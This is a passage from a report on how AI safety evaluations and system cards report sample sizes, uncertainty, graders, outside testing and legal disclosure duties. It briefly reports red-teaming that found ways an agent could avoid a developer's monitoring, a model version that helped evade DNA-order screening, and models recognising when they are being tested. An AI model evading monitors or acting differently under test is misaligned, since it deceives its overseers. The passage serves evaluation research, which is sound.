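| State which risks the test leaves out | 34% of 210 safety benchmarks (Yu and colleagues) | One author did the initial coding |
| Choose items at random | 17.1% of 445 benchmarks, at least in part (Bean and colleagues) | Reviewers often disagreed |
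| Report uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% of 445 benchmarks (Bean and colleagues) | Few safety benchmarks; no separate figure for intervals |
| Allow for groups of related items | Not measured | |
| Use enough items to detect an important difference | Not measured | |
| Run the test several times | Not measured | |
| Record seeds | Not measured | |
| Give temperature and token limit | At most 6.1% and 4.4% of 50,461 results (Reuel and colleagues, 2026) | The original source may give them |
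| Pin an agent's container | None of 8 agent benchmarks (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi) | Very small sample, one auditor |
| Check the grader against people | Not measured | |
| Report exclusions and failed runs | Not measured | |
| Release code that runs unchanged | 12 of 31 safety benchmarks (Chu and colleagues) | Three topics, up to 2024 |
| Release item-level scores and transcripts | Not measured | |
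| Have another party report the result | 1.8% of 49,865 pairs (Reuel and colleagues, 2026) | The database is incomplete |

Nobody has measured how often benchmarks meet several of the norms that affect a safety score most. For example, graders were the largest source of variation in Messing's experiment, but nobody has counted how many safety benchmarks check theirs. Yu and colleagues mention that the practical steps benchmark authors take against uncertainty, such as having several people vote, mostly concern graders and human labels. This suggests that checks on graders are more common than confidence intervals, but Yu and colleagues give no number.

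The figures are also old for such a fast-moving field. The papers Bean and colleagues audited and the benchmarks Chu and colleagues audited run to 2024, and most came out before Miller's formulas for error bars and the government institutes' guidance. Reporting may have improved since, but the audits can't show whether it has. The Evaluation Cards collection is more recent, but its main findings concern settings, documentation and sources, not confidence intervals.

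### Whether checklists improve reporting

Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists, and their experience is the best available evidence on whether a checklist changes what authors write. Pineau and colleagues describe how NeurIPS introduced a checklist, a policy on submitting code and a challenge to reproduce papers all at once in 2019, so nobody can attribute a change at the conference that year to the checklist alone.

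Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed answers to a similar checklist for language processing research, from 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Compared with papers from before the checklist, more submissions reported summary statistics, such as means and error bars, and more gave their training settings. Progress may have stalled after that.

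The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Researchers had read the earlier papers themselves, but Magnusson and colleagues had only the authors' own answers for the later ones, and authors can tick "yes" for something that isn't there. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said they had provided code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. If authors overstate the other items to the same extent, a claimed rate of 60% would correspond to about 43%.

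Some authors probably ticked "yes" for every item just to get past the form. Submissions with more "yes" answers generally had a higher chance of acceptance, but those with all "yes" answers fell below that trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect many of these answers were inaccurate. The pattern also suggests that reviewers judged the papers rather than the answers on the form.

Authors also had little to gain from doing more than the form required. Submissions with a link to code were rated 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but they were accepted at almost the same rate as those without. Working code may bring more citations later. Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks whose code ran without changes had significantly more citations per day than those without accessible code, while benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not. However, well-known authors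 also attract more citations, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, went further in 2025 and published the completed checklists of all accepted papers, which might make authors more careful. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. One of the checklist's 23 questions is whether the paper gives descriptive statistics and makes clear whether a result is a single run, an average or a maximum.

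An author who answers "no" to such a question is supposed to explain why. In the main part of the conference, Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of these explanations poor because they were empty or very short. They also found that 6% of all checklists contained contradictory answers. For instance, an author might say that the paper has no experiments, then answer "yes" to a question about how the experiments were set up. The submission software could automatically block most of these contradictions.

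A short explanation can still be good, though. "We could afford only one run" is six words long and gives readers what they need. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would catch empty answers but would also push authors to pad good ones. Asking directly for the number of runs would work better, because a number is harder to pad and easier to check.

Bean and colleagues' review is a rough test of whether checklists work. NeurIPS has asked authors about error bars since 2019, and the language-processing conferences have asked about summary statistics since 2020. Most of the 445 benchmark papers in the review appeared after that, many of them at these conferences, but only 16% had an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test. The checklists may have raised that figure, but they clearly didn't make such reporting normal. One reason is that authors only have to state whether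 a paper includes error bars, and they can answer "no" and still have the paper accepted.

No study has compared similar papers from the same period with and without a checklist. A conference could quite easily do this by asking reviewers to verify the answers on a random half of its submissions, telling those authors in advance, and then comparing how many papers in each half report intervals and the number of runs. So far, the evidence shows at most that a checklist can prompt authors to add some details, and that unchecked answers overstate how many they added.

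Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi would rather have the evaluation software write the record. Every zero in their audit was for something authors had left out, and they found no false statements. They therefore wrote additions of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent programs save each run's settings to a file. This should work well for details such as a temperature, a token limit or a container digest, but authors would still have to explain why they chose their items and what their interval is meant to cover, and reviewers would have to read those explanations.

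## What AI developers disclose and what rules require

The audits in the previous section covered published benchmarks. A developer deciding whether to release a model relies mostly on its own tests. Outsiders learn about these tests from the system card (also called a model card or model report) that the developer publishes with the model. Developers largely choose what goes into these documents, although the European Union and California now set some minimum requirements.

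### Three model reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so a gap doesn't mean that the developer ignored it. They were among the most detailed reports at the time, and some other companies had published too little to compare.

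For most tests, two of the three analysts scored the report separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. Only one analyst initially scored the Gemini report. The analysts also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew how to apply it but were not neutral about whether its criteria matter.

| Report | Most criteria met, at least in part, for any one test | Labelled interval on the virology test | Human baseline on the virology test |
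|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | Yes | No |

STREAM has 23 criteria if alternatives such as human and automated grading count as one. Sixteen of them were met at least in part by at least one of the reports, and eight were met in full by at least one. No single report met nearly that many for any one test, so each developer could have improved its report considerably by adopting the reporting practices of the other two.

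The last two columns cover the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory problems. All three developers used a version of it. The Gemini report showed how precise its score was, but not whether it was above or below a human expert's. The other two reports gave the expert score, but readers couldn't tell whether the gap between model and expert might be noise.

Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Gemini's results on six chemical and biological tests. The model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This is much more worrying than Google DeepMind's own chart, which showed an improvement over earlier Gemini models. The comparison with experts is imperfect for the virology test because the experts answered a harder version.

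The choice of question format can hide a difference between models, as the o3 report shows. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a version that required them to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling, which a confidence interval around either 59% would not have revealed. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that its own format might limit the scores.

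Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. It described the subject of the questions but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Readers can still use the number of questions to estimate the uncertainty in a score. With 33 independent questions and a score near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 17 percentage points to each side.

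None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They included no example questions, no full account of how the team drew out the model's abilities, and no concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would combine results above and below those thresholds into a decision.

The comparison covers only three reports from one spring, and only their chemical and biological benchmarks, so it can't show how the whole industry reports today. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

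### What reports say about the evaluators

STREAM says little about who did the testing and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 for this information, 13 by developers and seven by outside organisations. It scored each report from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine components, including the evaluators' identity, their access to the model, their independence, and whether anyone had reviewed the work.

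The average score was 0.86. Reports usually described what the team had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but 13 of the 20 gave no information about the evaluators' access or resources, and none covered these comprehensively. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model's low score reflects the model itself or the evaluators' lack of time and access.

Only three reports, all from developers, mentioned how the evaluators were chosen or paid. None of the seven outside reports did, although readers value outside reports mainly for their independence. But the outside reports scored slightly higher overall, averaging about 1.0 against 0.8 for developers.

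Scores also varied within organisations. Google DeepMind's four documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so a company that reports thoroughly once may not do so the next time. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a team that had no outside review and explained why would get full marks for that component.

Staufer and colleagues also recommend stating what would make a result out of date, such as further training or a change in how people use the model. The refusal team could write, "This result applies to the 1 October 2026 version and no longer applies if the developer changes the model or its filters."

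### System cards in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has separate sections on refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and agents. The table is based on selected sections. "Not in text" means the written description of the test doesn't give the detail, though a results table, a chart or another part of the card might.

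| Test | Number of items | Trials per item | Uncertainty | Safeguards outside the model | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests from real use | Not in text | Not in text | General warning that scores vary | Off | Checks responses and actions against OpenAI's policies; no check of the grader in text |
| Harmful requests to agents | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text | Judges actions as well as the final response; no check in text |
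| Fixed set of jailbreaks | Not in text | Not in text | 95% intervals; method not in text | Off | Not in text |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Not in text | Results by number of attempts | Not in text | Off | Judges whether responses could help with harm; no check in text |
| Hidden instructions in data that the model reads | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text |

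The card is clearer about what the scores mean than about how precise they are. OpenAI explains that it built the set of difficult requests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates don't represent normal use. For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI uses the safety equivalent of pass^k, counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt, and shows how this rate changes as the attacker gets more attempts.

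How OpenAI chose its requests also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two equally safe models each comply with 8% of requests, independently of each other. A test built from the first model's failures would give that model a failure rate of 100% and the second about 8%. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its fixed jailbreaks, which attackers had designed to work on older models. An attacker that adapts to each model, as in the multi-turn test, allows a fairer comparison.

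Some of the percentages are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks with hidden instructions, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attack either succeeds or fails, 99.79% could mean one successful attack in 476, with a 95% interval for the failure rate from 0.04% to 1.2%. It could also mean 210 successful attacks in 100,000, with a 95% interval from 0.18% to 0.24%. The model scored 99.99% in another test, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions. A plain average of pass-or-fail results can round to 99.99% only if there were at least 6,667 results and at least one failure, so this test was probably large.

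In a test of image inputs, GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on hateful content. OpenAI says the drop was not statistically significant, but doesn't name a statistical test or give a confidence interval for the change in the text, so readers can't tell how large a decline is still possible.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks to look for misbehaviour by agents. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The system card's safety overview gives this ratio without the counts, though a later chapter covers the simulation at length. Readers need the counts to interpret the ratio, because a drop from 10 flags to 5 could easily be chance, while a drop from 1,000 to 500 almost certainly would not be.

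OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 gives the number of items for at least one biology test, Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. According to the card's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Because the results are unpublished, the model can't have learned them in training. Even with 21 independent items, a simple right-or-wrong score near 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Results from the same academic may be correlated, so the effective sample size could be closer to seven. OpenAI calls the test exploratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also puts the evaluations it used to assess its risk thresholds in different sections from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which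 scores mattered for the decision.

Anthropic releases the same model in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a refusal score for one form does not apply to the other. Two days after publishing the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections where the label was "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation, from "max" to "high".

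OpenAI has also made corrections, revising GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September because the original test had been misconfigured. Both companies list such changes with dates at the start of the card, so anyone who has quoted an old figure can find out that it changed. OpenAI's list also shows that it added information about which alignment tests it built after training the model. That timing affects whether the tests count as fresh.

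Comparing a score with one from an older card is usually a mistake. OpenAI warns that its graders, datasets and policies change, and that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. Reasoning effort can also differ. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI made this setting visible by showing scores as a curve across effort levels instead of a single number.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's cards much fuller than OpenAI's. In *GPT-5.6*, he called that model's card "a light read" and wrote that it lacked many things an Anthropic card would contain. However, length is a poor guide to statistical reporting, because a card can describe many tests in detail without giving the number of trials for any of them.

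### Reports by outside evaluators

METR and the British government's AI Security Institute publish evaluations of models they did not build. *Audit Cards* gave METR's three reports an average score of about 0.8. It gave reports by government institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 about 1.2 each, because the institutes justified their methods and described the limitations of their evaluations more fully.

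Those scores cover reports up to early 2025 and don't measure statistical quality, so they don't reflect METR's checks on its time-horizon intervals or the British institute's reading of transcripts.

A report on a security test needs different information. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR describes how two researchers spent three weeks looking for ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They found several, and also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. A single gap of this kind is a finding even without a confidence interval. It matters more to report the length of the test, which shows how hard the researchers looked, and the date of the system tested (21 July), which shows which version had the gaps.

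SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example of how to report model access. It gives the dates on which OpenAI provided each version and lists the safeguards that were on in each. One version had its biological filters off, leaving only the model's own refusals to stop harmful requests. This version rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

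A report that named only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have given a refusal rate near zero or of 100%, depending on which version was tested. The result also shows that an outside test can lead a developer to change a model before release. Without the number of requests, a 100% refusal rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, as the rule of three shows. If the new version was trained on similar requests, testing it on fresh ones would give even better evidence.

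SecureBio first had access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received the updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. It published its results on 2 December, 15 days after the release, so anyone judging the model on release day had only OpenAI's account.

Developers often summarise outside evaluations in their own cards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has sections on tests by the British institute and Apollo Research. Anthropic's November card has a section on a METR report, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These summaries are useful pointers, but the evaluator's own report is worth finding because the developer has an interest in which findings get the most space.

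### How access terms limit what readers can check

Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the terms affect what they can publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

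OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These terms are much better for readers than a veto, but each leaves something readers can't check. A redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion, a delay can mean the report comes out after people have started to rely on the model, and an agreed scope can exclude the system that has the problem.

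METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. As a result, readers can't recompute the estimate or judge how much weight the evidence deserves.

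Even a small redaction can matter. Suppose an outside team runs the refusal test in four risk categories of 50 requests each, and all 16 compliances fall in one category. The failure rate there is 32%. If the developer removes the breakdown because it would show attackers where to look, the public sees only 8%. The evaluator could still write:

> The developer removed the results for each category for security reasons. The failure rate varies greatly between categories, and the highest is above the overall rate. The removed results do not change our conclusion that the safeguard needs more work.

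With this, readers can interpret the 8% without learning which category is weak. An access agreement should therefore give the evaluator the right to describe each redaction and to say whether the public version is misleading without the redacted material. It should also set a maximum length for any delay.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

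The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does.

Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to scientific rigour in evaluations, including internal validity (the result is sound for the conditions tested), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Signatories also commit to using state-of-the-art methods to draw out the model's abilities, giving evaluation teams enough time and access, and, in most cases, using independent outside evaluators. They may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps to protect held-out items. The appendix sets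 no minimum number of items or runs.

Most of this information goes to the AI Office, not the public. Signatories send the office a model report, which includes a sample of inputs and outputs from the evaluations. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive material from it. The AI Office could therefore have enough detail to question a confidence interval while the public sees only a general description of the result.

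California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main reporting duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

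The developer may redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. The AAIMES Network post and STREAM recommend something close to this for sensitive details. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

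California's law requires summaries of results, but not sample sizes, intervals or grader checks. A developer could probably comply by writing that its model stayed below the company's threshold in every biological test. The law covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it doesn't apply to most ordinary refusal tests. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have more effect on how developers report statistics. A developer might breach it by presenting the best of five runs as typical.

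### Developers' reasons for disclosing little

Security is the most obvious reason for leaving out details, and some testing methods are also commercially valuable. For such methods, Reed and colleagues recommend a public statement from an independent body that has seen the details, as STREAM proposes. For test questions, they suggest removing the most sensitive part, such as the name of a pathogen. Both suggestions are reasonable, but security explains only some of the gaps, because knowing the number of trials or how an interval was calculated would give an attacker almost no help.

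Time pressure is a better explanation for missing statistics. Teams often test a model in the last weeks before release, while the developer is still changing it. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to its final report, and received new versions to test with a week left. But a team that has produced a score already knows how many items and trials it used, so it can report those numbers even when time is short. Repeated runs and human checks of the grader take longer. If the developer skips them, it can say so in the card and add them later, since OpenAI and Anthropic already update their cards after publication.

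Contamination is a good reason to keep most of a test private, but Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example carries little risk.

Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together and not commit to fixed thresholds in advance. This is reasonable, because the science is young and a benchmark can turn out to be faulty. Reed and colleagues ask developers to publish, before testing, an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher level of risk. These thresholds would not be binding, and the developer could later revise them with an explanation. Publishing them would be especially useful for recent models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that OpenAI reports more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. Developers could also state before testing how far they would discount a reassuring score for this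 reason.
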